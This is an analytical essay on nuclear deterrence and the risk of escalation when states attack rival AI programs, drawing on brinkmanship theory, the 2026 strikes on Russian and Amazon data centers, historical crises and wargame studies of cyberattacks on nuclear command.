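A leader who would never order a full nuclear strike can still take steps that make all-out war more likely. When both sides have a secure second strike, threatening a full strike is unconvincing because carrying it out would be suicidal. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a more believable alternative, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state raises the danger of all-out war for both sides and can't be sure of controlling what follows.

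Schelling's analogy is two people in a boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other probably won't believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip, the other has a reason to row. He also compares the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper as you go down, where nobody knows exactly where they will slip. Brinkmanship means deliberately going some way down that slope while roped to the adversary.

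Several of the six responses work partly by raising the risk of a larger war. A nuclear alert makes accidents and false alarms more dangerous. A limited nuclear strike does direct damage, but Schelling thought it also put the enemy at greater risk of total war, a risk the state that fired would share. Conventional fighting also raises the risk of a larger war to some extent. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* opens with a passage from Schelling's later work in which he argues that this is a main consequence of limited war.

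It is harder to make an enemy reverse something than to keep it from starting. Before the attack, the victim only has to convince the attacker that striking would be dangerous. Afterwards, the victim may want the attacker to stop its own program or allow the damaged one to be rebuilt. Schelling observed that to enforce such demands, a country often has to start hurting or endangering both sides and continue until the other gives way. One of his examples is a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance. The total risk reaches almost 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year. Rebuilding an AI program might well take a year, so a leader could hardly keep up this pressure for that long.

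The political scientist Robert Powell turned these ideas into formal models. His *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. Resolve rises with what the state would gain by winning and lose by giving in, and falls as the possible disaster gets worse. On the illustrative scale above, a leader who sees a 40% chance of subjugation faces an expected loss of 40, and would accept up to a 4% risk of all-out war to remove that danger entirely. At a 10% chance of subjugation, the limit would be 1%.

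In a crisis, each side raises the risk a little and hopes that the other will back down. Fearon compares this to an auction and contrasts it with a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. Powell stresses that neither leader has to be reckless to do this, since both may hate raising the risk and still prefer it to giving in.

In Powell's model, there would be no crisis if everyone knew which state was more resolute, because the other state would expect to lose and would give way at the start. Crises occur when each side thinks it is probably more resolute. This makes brinkmanship over AI unusually dangerous. The victim may think its independence is at stake, while the attacker may think an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone. Both could be willing to run very large risks, and neither would have much history from which to judge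 the other's resolve.

The defender's resolve also affects how much force an attacker uses. The Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), a notice for a lecture by Powell, describes a trade-off in which using more force improves a state's chance of prevailing but raises the risk of losing control. In a modified model, Powell found that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. A government that convincingly showed how much it valued its AI program might therefore face covert sabotage instead of missiles, though it might not prevent an attack altogether.

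The main objection to Schelling's theory is that leaders may keep more control than it assumes. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* notes that brinkmanship depends on a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and scholars disagree about whether wars start that way. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that they don't. If Mueller is right, the risk in a crisis comes mainly from leaders' decisions, and an attacker could hope that a sensible opponent would always stop in time.

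This objection has two partial answers. First, brinkmanship can put pressure on leaders who believe in the danger, even if they overestimate it. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's conclusion that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone coldly choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to influence Soviet choices. Second, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, argues that human emotions can themselves introduce chance into bargaining. A leader in full control of the weapons may still react with more anger or fear than the attacker expected.

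### When the program belongs to an ally

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. According to *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026), the United States makes this promise to more than thirty countries, mostly in Europe and Asia. Acton and Panda consider nuclear threats most obviously credible when a state's own existence is in danger. A threat made on behalf of an ally is therefore harder to believe, because the United States would have to risk its own cities over an attack on another country.

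In the model, an American president might put the loss of an ally's independence at 10 and the loss of America's own at 100. With r = 0.5, a nuclear reply on the ally's behalf is then worth at most 5, so it fails the test even at the lower cost of 20. The ally may well put its own loss at 100. Britain and France could decide for themselves whether to reply, but Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons of their own.

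The president might also worry that other allies would stop trusting American promises if the United States did nothing. This would be another reason to respond, but not necessarily with nuclear weapons, since a conventional response might reassure those allies just as well at much less risk.

American planners have tried to make the promise more believable through damage limitation, since striking an enemy's nuclear forces first might reduce the harm to the United States. Acton and Panda report a long-running dispute about whether this could work against Russia or China. Critics also think that allies' doubts come mainly from a lack of trust in the United States, and that more warheads wouldn't fix this. Acton and Panda judge that those doubts are now unprecedented, partly because Americans are debating whether the alliances serve U.S. interests.

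An attacker might therefore see an allied country's AI program as a safer target than an American one. For now it would have little reason to attack one, since no ally has a frontier program. The supply chain for American AI is a more tempting target. It depends on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea, both treaty allies, and above all on processors from Taiwan, which the United States has no treaty obligation to defend. Destroying the factories that make these products would set back America's AI program, so a president might treat it as an attack on the United States regardless of treaty obligations.

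An ally that lost its AI program and saw the United States do little about it might decide to build nuclear weapons of its own. Acton and Panda already see more interest in this among allied publics and elites than at any time since the Cold War. Anyone planning a later attack on AI programs could then have to consider more than nine nuclear-armed states.

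## What happened when nuclear-armed states were attacked?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several nuclear-armed states have come under attack. They have usually absorbed limited attacks or answered them without nuclear weapons. In the most relevant case, Ukraine struck Russian data centers in October 2026 and Russia replied with conventional weapons. These cases are weaker evidence of how a state would respond to an attack meant to stop a superintelligence, which nobody has tried.

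### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Overnight into October 8, Ukrainian drones started a fire at a Yandex data center in Sasovo, a town in Russia's Ryazan region. Yandex provides Russians with email, payments, taxis and cloud computing. No one was injured, but the site stopped working completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) described the strike as the first major attack on a Russian data center.

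A second strike knocked out several modules of a Yandex center in Kaluga on October 9. The company's shares fell about 4%, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). On October 11 drones shut down a third Yandex center, in Vladimir. Ukraine then hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. By October 23 it had also hit a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte, Euronews reported in *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

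Many of the people affected had nothing to do with AI. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes failures at news sites, a café chain, St. Petersburg's airport and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose. Some users of Yandex's payment service said they couldn't reach their money. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reports that repairs would take months, and experts told Euronews they might take years.

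The damage to Russian AI is harder to judge. Ukraine hit the data centers housing all three of Yandex's supercomputers for training models. These run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted a further setback. Yandex later said all three had survived. If so, Russia mainly lost buildings, power connections and time. Those losses still hurt an industry already struggling to get enough chips and electricity, as The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported.

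Spare computing capacity was also scarce. Customers had already taken nearly 90% of the cloud resources available in Russia, and some companies began looking for capacity abroad, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Hyatt (2026) reported on November 3, in *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*, that Putin had ordered data centers to reserve capacity that the state could claim at 24 hours' notice.

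### Who attacked data centers first?

Ukraine and Russia each say they were retaliating. Russian President Vladimir Putin said, "They started it." Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind to Russian strikes, including attacks on data centers, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

The dates support Ukraine's account, at least for data centers, because Russia attacked three of them in Kyiv before the attack on Sasovo. On September 25 it hit a building that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, and the next day it hit another company's center, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The second center had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. On September 30 Russia's Defense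 Ministry announced a strike on a third center, which it described as a main point for exchanging internet traffic on behalf of Ukraine's armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

Putin may have had a different first attack in mind. He was answering the founder of an online marketplace who had brought up Ukrainian attacks on the company's warehouses, and he also mentioned energy facilities in his answer. In a long war, either side can nearly always find an earlier attack to retaliate for.

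Ukraine's stated motive also makes the case an imperfect match for a plan to stop dangerous AI. Ukraine presented the strikes as retaliation for attacks on its own data centers, and did not claim that Yandex was about to build something that had to be stopped.

### How Russia responded

Russia's first military responses came before Putin had commented publicly on the attacks. On October 10 it struck a data center in Odesa and a Ukrainian bank's facility in Kyiv, according to Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026). On October 13 Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the government was discussing the attacks. The next day Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity but didn't mention the attacks in the public part.

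On October 15 Putin told a business forum that Ukraine had made the first move and Russia had started to respond. In *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026), The Moscow Times interpreted this as a promise to retaliate for the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza was less sure, because when Putin listed data centers he could have meant the Ukrainian ones that Russia was hitting. None of the remarks the two outlets quoted mentioned nuclear weapons.

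Four days later a Russian ballistic missile attack destroyed a Datagroup data center. The company had kept its services running from backup sites after the September strike, but this time it said it could not restore the center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counted five such strikes in October, based on the Russian Defense Ministry's reports.

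Russia also kept attacking other infrastructure. Its targets in a mass attack on the power grid in November included Europe's largest substation (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*). On November 28 its drones struck critical infrastructure in Kyiv (Hodunova, 2026, *Russian drones target critical infrastructure in Kyiv, residential building in Kharkiv*). It is unclear how much of this was retaliation for the data centers, since Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power system for years. By early December Russia had not used a nuclear weapon.

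### Medvedev's article

On November 23, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the most explicit nuclear statement of these weeks. In an article for the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, he wrote that Ukraine, NATO countries and some other Western states had "formally, in a number of cases" already created situations that could lead to a Russian nuclear strike.

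Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026) quotes an English translation in which Russia "considers the possibility" of a strike, which sounds as though leaders had discussed one. The Russian verb in the passage that the state broadcaster Vesti published is closer to "allows for". Medvedev was probably making the legal point that events had already met the conditions in Russia's 2024 doctrine. The passages of Medvedev's article that the press quoted don't mention data centers, so the article may have little to do with them.

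Medvedev then gave a reason for restraint, writing that the president always considers "the proportionality between the actual damage inflicted and the retaliatory measures". According to the newspaper Kommersant, he also wrote that Russia had never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war because it had not needed to. He named two things that could justify striking first: a Western transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, open or secret, and a massive conventional attack that threatened Russia's existence or would cause it unacceptable damage.

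These claims are hard to reconcile. Kommersant also quotes Medvedev as writing that when the doctrine's conditions arise, the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons. If they had already arisen several times, the president would have failed in that duty each time. The doctrine itself only permits nuclear use, so the appeal to proportionality better describes how Russia has behaved.

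In February 2026, Medvedev had said people could infer that no significant threat to Russia had arisen because it had not used nuclear weapons, according to TASS's *Russia follows its nuclear doctrine*. By November he was writing that the conditions for using them had formally arisen and Russia had held back anyway. If his later account is right, an adversary can't work out Russia's threshold from the fact that it hasn't used nuclear weapons.

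It is uncertain how much weight to give any of this. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) describes Medvedev as an influential adviser with limited direct power, known for fiery rhetoric. *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski, 2024) argues that the doctrine is useful to Russia mainly for manipulating its adversaries. An article about how often those adversaries have crossed Russia's lines serves the same purpose.

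### Why the data centers were an easy case for restraint

Russia had little to gain from a nuclear reply. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The strikes therefore didn't cause Russia to lose an AI race it might have won. Ukraine also wasn't about to build a superintelligence and use it to rule Russia.

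If Putin had put the chance of subjugation at 1%, then in the earlier model of a leader's decision, with the same illustrative numbers, the benefit of a nuclear reply would have been 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 and the loss at least 20. His restraint would then be weak evidence of what a leader would do if the chance were 40%.

Yandex could also recover from the loss by moving its machines, repairing its buildings and renting space elsewhere. But a government that lost its AI program shortly before a rival finished a superintelligence might expect never to catch up.

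Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so it could retaliate within the existing war by hitting more data centers and substations. An attack on Chinese or American data centers in peacetime would be a much greater shock, and the victim would have to consider whether it was the start of a larger war. On the other hand, Russia had been using most of its conventional options for more than four years without winning, and it still didn't turn to nuclear weapons. In that respect, its restraint is more impressive than a peacetime government's would be.

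Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could have used one without fearing a nuclear reply from Ukraine itself. That makes Russia's restraint more informative. But Ukraine also had no way to follow up with a disarming nuclear strike, so Russian leaders had less to fear when the drones arrived. If the attacker were the United States, retaliation would be far more dangerous for Russia, and waiting might be too. The Ukrainian case can't show which danger would matter more.

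### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

Iran attacked American-owned computing seven months before the strikes on Yandex. In March 2026, early in the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the drones damaged the structures and cut power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore the resources and data that customers had kept at two of these facilities and nowhere else. Most customers had recovered from backups or copies stored elsewhere.

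The United States did not use nuclear weapons. Its bombing campaign was already under way when the data centers were hit, so nobody can say what further military response, if any, those strikes provoked. It would have been hard to argue that they threatened vital American interests, because they hit commercial cloud sites in two non-nuclear states, and no frontier training run is known to have depended on those sites.

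The case is better evidence about deterrence than about retaliation. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Iran, a much weaker country, from hitting American-owned data centers abroad, and Iran doesn't seem worried about doing it again. In October its security chief warned that data centers and the subsea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that was originally meant to cover ten square miles. A site like that could matter a great deal to an American AI developer, and an attack on it would be a better test of the American threshold for retaliation than the March strikes were.

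### Attacks on nuclear forces and home territory

Several earlier attacks came closer to a nuclear state's weapons or its heartland.

| Case | Attacker | What it attacked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sino-Soviet border crisis, 1969 | China, nuclear-armed | Soviet border guards | Soviet counterattacks and hints of strikes on China's nuclear sites, then talks |
| Early-warning radars, May 2024 | Ukraine, non-nuclear | Russian radars that detect incoming missiles | No military reply that Russia publicly tied to the radars |
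| Missile attacks on Israel, from April 2024 | Iran, non-nuclear | Air bases and cities | Conventional strikes on Iran |
| India-Pakistan fighting, May 2025 | Both nuclear-armed | Air bases and other sites in both countries | Four days of conventional fighting, then a ceasefire |
| Strategic bombers, June 2025 | Ukraine, non-nuclear | Russian aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons | A large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukraine |

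Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars are the clearest case of an attack that met a declared condition for nuclear use. The radars help Russia detect a nuclear attack, and Russia's doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. American officials worried that Russia might see the strikes as an attempt to blind it. But Ukraine damaged only part of the radar network and had no nuclear missiles to send through the gap. The same damage from an American weapon could have looked like preparation for a first strike.

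In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. Some of the aircraft were bombers that had been firing conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them. The attack did not touch Russia's missile silos, mobile launchers or submarines, and Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack was never in doubt. Russian officials also played down the damage, which made it easier for Russia not to escalate.

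India and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states in the table that bombed each other's territory from the air. India described its first strikes as measured and said they hit militant camps. By the fourth day it was striking Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan indicated that the body in charge of nuclear decisions would meet, but its defense minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. This may have been a nuclear signal or just confusion.

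The ceasefire came later the same day, after pressure from the United States and others, although India disputes how much the Americans contributed. If the United States and China were fighting over AI, they would have no stronger outside power to push them toward a ceasefire.

Iran has fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel since April 2024. Israel and its partners intercepted most of them, and Israel could hurt Iran badly with conventional weapons, so it had little use for nuclear ones. Israel's position was much worse in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked its forces in the territories it occupied. According to a witness speaking decades later, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration on the second day of the war, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. If the account is right, the government held back even when it was frightened by a surprise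 attack, but it did discuss the nuclear option.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis is the closest precedent for a strong nuclear state deciding whether to destroy a weaker one's strategic program. In March of that year, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow.

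Over the following months Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. China's arsenal would only grow, which would seem to favor an early attack under Fearon's argument about commitment problems.

The Soviet Union didn't attack, for at least three plausible reasons, and border talks began in October. Soviet leaders couldn't be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon, and even one that survived might have reached a city in the Soviet Far East. They also had to consider American opposition and a long conventional war against a country of about 800 million people. Finally, the threat may have been a bluff, and it did help bring China to the negotiating table.

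The Soviet threat was risky even if it was a bluff. Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet negotiators' arrival might be cover for a surprise attack. Most of the leaders left Beijing, and China put its forces on alert. A weaker state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons soon may prepare to use them, even if the stronger state does not intend to strike.

The main lesson for AI is probably that a small and vulnerable arsenal can still make a much stronger state hesitate. China today has hundreds of warheads and missiles that can reach the United States. But Soviet leaders could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, as they then did for 22 years. Someone who thinks a rival's superintelligence would kill everybody has less reason to tolerate the rival building it.

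### The attacks that nobody made

Governments tend to avoid attacks they expect to lead to nuclear war. The cases so far are therefore mostly attacks that the attackers judged safe enough, not a random sample.

To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose attackers consider 100 operations against nuclear states over several decades. Eighty carry a 0.1% risk of nuclear retaliation each, and the other 20 carry a 20% risk each. If the attackers can tell the difference, they carry out the 80 and abandon the rest. There would then be a 92% chance that no nuclear retaliation occurs, even though the average risk across all 100 operations was about 4%. A later planner who took this record as proof that such attacks are safe, and then attempted one of the 20 dangerous operations, would face 200 times the risk of each attack in the record.

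Even without selection, the record would be limited evidence because it contains only seven main cases, counting the two sets of data center strikes and the five in the table. If each had carried a 10% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 48% chance of seeing none. Counting every drone raid separately would make the sample look much larger, but raids in the same war are far from independent.

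Records survive of some attacks that were considered but not carried out. In October 1962 American military leaders wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba and then invade, but President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. Decades later Americans learned that Soviet forces on the island also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion, making the plan even more dangerous than American leaders had thought.

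Attackers also change their plans to reduce the risk. For much of the war in Ukraine, the United States refused to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, partly because it feared escalation. In the fall of 2022 American intelligence analysts reportedly put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50% if Ukraine routed the Russian army around Kherson. Russia withdrew its troops in November without being routed, so the estimate was never tested.

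The record is still informative despite selection. Attackers misjudge risks and sometimes go ahead despite their allies' worries, as Ukraine did with the radars, so the record probably includes a few fairly dangerous attacks. The absence of nuclear retaliation for those attacks is some evidence that a nuclear state will tolerate a good deal of damage while it remains confident in its own survival and its nuclear forces.

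Most attackers in the historical record had limited aims and could have called off an attack that looked too likely to end in nuclear war. Attackers trying to stop superintelligence would probably be less cautious, because someone who believes that inaction means extinction might accept a 10% or 20% risk of retaliation that an ordinary government would refuse. They would be choosing among operations that are missing from the record because earlier attackers considered them too risky.

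## How could a limited attack turn nuclear without anyone intending it?

A government that attacks a rival's AI program only to stop it could still end up in a nuclear war. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, which happens when the other side finds an action far more threatening than the attacker expected. It differs from brinkmanship, in which a leader raises the risk on purpose. The danger is probably greatest when an attack damages something the defender's nuclear forces also use, because the defender has to guess whether that damage was deliberate.

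### Shared facilities and networks

Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear functions share facilities, networks or weapons, so an attack on one also affects the other. In a Carnegie Endowment report by Russian and Chinese experts, the term covers missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, forces that share support structures, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear command systems.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Suppose China disabled American satellites during a war over Taiwan to help its conventional missiles get through. If those satellites were also used to detect a nuclear attack, American officials would lose part of their nuclear warning and might not believe that China only wanted to win the local battle.

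*Escalation through Entanglement* names three sources of pressure on the defender:

- Crisis instability: it fears losing its nuclear forces and considers using them first.
- Misinterpreted warning: it mistakes a conventional operation for preparation for nuclear use, even if it expects its own forces to survive.
- The damage-limitation window: it fears losing the systems it would need to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, and considers acting while they still work.

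An attack on an AI program's data center or power supply might also disable a military network, and the attacker may not have known the two were connected. States have good reason to hide which sites their nuclear forces depend on, since an enemy could use that information to choose targets. Only the defender can take the most reliable precaution, which is to keep its nuclear systems separate from the infrastructure its AI program uses before any attack.

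Mistaking nuclear missiles for conventional ones can also make a successful attack more dangerous than a failed one. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting Chinese DF-26 missiles that they believe are conventional. If the missiles turned out to be nuclear, a successful strike would accidentally destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent.

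### How much AI computing do nuclear programs share?

Public information shows that AI developers and nuclear weapons programs share companies, chips and models. There is much less evidence that they share buildings, and no public evidence that launch orders pass through the data centers that train frontier models.

The clearest overlap is at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, which mainly simulates nuclear weapons, runs on accelerator chips from AMD, which also sells such chips to AI companies. The Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a joint contract since 2022. These four are among the five companies that own most of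 the world's AI computing capacity, but they generally keep classified work in isolated facilities.

Conventional forces use AI more directly. The American military's Maven system proposes targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage, according to Defense One (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had spent billions on AI, partly to test whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes. The newspaper also called AI critical to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the armed forces were seeking AI in every domain, including tools to support commanders' decisions.

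None of this makes an ordinary training cluster a nuclear target. Even destroying El Capitan wouldn't prevent a launch, because the laboratories that use it design and maintain warheads but don't command them. But officials might see the strike as an attack on the nuclear weapons program. A data center that supported a working missile shield would be more dangerous to hit, because its loss could create the damage-limitation pressure that Acton describes. China reveals less about its facilities than the United States does, so an attacker would know less about which ones had a nuclear role.

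Conventional and nuclear systems could become harder to tell apart. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* recommends examining AI both in nuclear command and in the conventional sensors, platforms and intelligence systems around it. Leaders may rely on those conventional systems in a crisis even if they aren't labeled nuclear.

### Intrusions that look like preparation

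An attacker trying to spoil a training run might break into a supplier or network that the target's military also uses. Investigators might then find foreign code near a nuclear command system. Code planted for spying can look much like code planted for sabotage, and a state planning a disarming strike might well begin with such an intrusion.

How alarming the discovery should be depends heavily on what officials already believed. By Bayes' rule,

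odds of a first strike after the discovery = odds before × L

where L is how many times more likely such an intrusion is if a first strike is coming than if it isn't. Suppose L is 100. On a quiet day, when officials put the chance of a first strike at 1 in 100,000, the discovery raises it to about 1 in 1,000. If an attack on the country's data centers has already raised the chance to 1%, the same discovery raises it to about 50%.

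L should be lower if the attacker is known to be breaking into computers everywhere to stop AI development, because an intrusion near nuclear command is then less surprising. With L at 5, the chance would rise from 1% to only about 5%. Frightened officials may not make this correction, particularly if they don't believe the attacker's stated aim.

The chain can stop here if the defender investigates before it reacts, and it usually has time to do so when it has found code rather than incoming missiles. Gaining covert remote control of nuclear command is also extremely difficult, as Lindsay (2020) emphasizes, so an intruder near the system is usually far from controlling it. But Lindsay also warns that such operations can confuse decisions and give states reasons to misrepresent their strength. If the defender hides how much still works, the attacker may misjudge the defender's strength in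 turn.

The network's design also affects the risk. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralized command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entangled and complex networks make inadvertent escalation and accidental use more likely. A government therefore can't remove the risk by connecting everything to one well-guarded center.

### Losing warning or communications

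On November 24, 1961, the headquarters of the American bomber force lost contact with an early-warning radar in Greenland and with the air defense command in Colorado at the same moment. Officers thought the lines were separate, so an attack seemed plausible, and bomber crews prepared to take off. The crew of a bomber already flying near the radar reported that the radar was intact. The lines had all run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

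An attack on AI infrastructure could cause the same confusion on a larger scale. If the attacker cuts power or communications to stop computing, a nuclear commander might lose contact with a radar or a base without knowing why. An independent source of information can stop the escalation, as the bomber did in 1961, but only if the attack hasn't disabled that source as well.

Two lines are much less likely to fail together if their failures are independent. If each fails on one day in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If they also share a relay station that fails on one day in ten thousand, losing both becomes about 100 times more common. A nationwide cyberattack or blackout can similarly disable many systems at once. Ukraine's 2024 strikes on Russian radars, by contrast, left most of the warning network working.

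### Fear of losing the weapons

A leader who expects to lose nuclear forces may want to use them before that happens. Analysts call this "use it or lose it", and Acton points out that the fear can matter even when it is unfounded. After an attack on its AI program, the defender might see intrusions, strikes near missile bases and a rival whose AI is improving quickly, and infer that the attacker has found a way to disarm it.

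But the fear alone is a poor reason to launch. Firing first would almost guarantee the nuclear war the leader fears, so it makes some sense only if the leader thinks that war is nearly certain anyway and that going first would limit the damage. A state with submarines at sea can also wait and still be able to retaliate. The pressure to fire first should be greater for a state that has a small arsenal at known locations or has lost contact with its submarines.

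### Minutes to decide

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Officers need part of that time to detect the launch, check it and reach the leader, who may have less than ten minutes left to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attacker who fired missiles at data centers could force this decision on a defender that didn't yet know what the missiles were aimed at or what warheads they carried.

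Time pressure also affects decisions made before an attack. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may authorize lower-ranking commanders to launch (predelegation) or automate part of the response. Either helps preserve its ability to retaliate but removes people who might have recognized a mistake. The simplest way to prevent a mistaken launch under time pressure is a policy of waiting for impact before retaliating, which is much easier to follow if enough weapons will survive to retaliate with.

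### Wargames on hacking nuclear command

The best experimental evidence on these fears comes from a wargame described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its 580 players took part at places including military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. They played in 115 teams of four to six people, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded more of the country and considered using nuclear weapons first.

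The researchers randomly varied whether a team had an exploit, a cyber weapon likely to stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. They also randomly varied whether a team learned that the rival had such a weapon against it.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
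| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No vulnerable team used nuclear weapons unless it also had an exploit, which is evidence against the idea that vulnerability makes leaders rush to fire. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had made them more restrained in using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

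The exploit was more dangerous because it made teams confident. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both. A little over 30% of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that explicitly planned to attack the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command. Many players thought such an attack was less escalatory than other options, or that the rival might not trace it.

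Some teams responded to vulnerability by turning to predelegation or automatic retaliation. One authorized lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command network succeeded. Under those orders, an attacker who broke the network while trying to stop an AI program could have triggered a nuclear strike.

Schneider and colleagues wanted to test a worst case, so they gave players a stronger cyber weapon than most states are likely to have. The teams faced no live opponent, and the vulnerable teams knew about a weakness their rival had not yet exploited. Their restraint is therefore fairly good evidence of how people act when they know they are vulnerable, but weak evidence of how they would react to discovering an attack in progress. Only 9% of the games in the second scenario included nuclear use, about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21% and 11% is uncertain.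 About 16% of players considered themselves nuclear experts, and none was responsible for a real country.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a separate experiment with more experienced players, a set of crisis games held in early 2023 for people with at least ten years in national security. The organizers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. This is mildly reassuring about how leaders would react to a rival's AI in general, but the games didn't test how they would react to a rival that had just used AI to attack.

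### Does the public react differently to cyberattacks?

A cyberattack may provoke less anger than a bomb that does the same damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with survey experiments in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019). Here, a firebreak is a difference between kinds of attack that people treat as a reason not to escalate.

Schneider (2018) describes a survey design with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The survey measured support for retaliatory air strikes. Comparing attacks with the same effects separates the reaction to the weapon from the reaction to the harm. Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks with the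 same effects.

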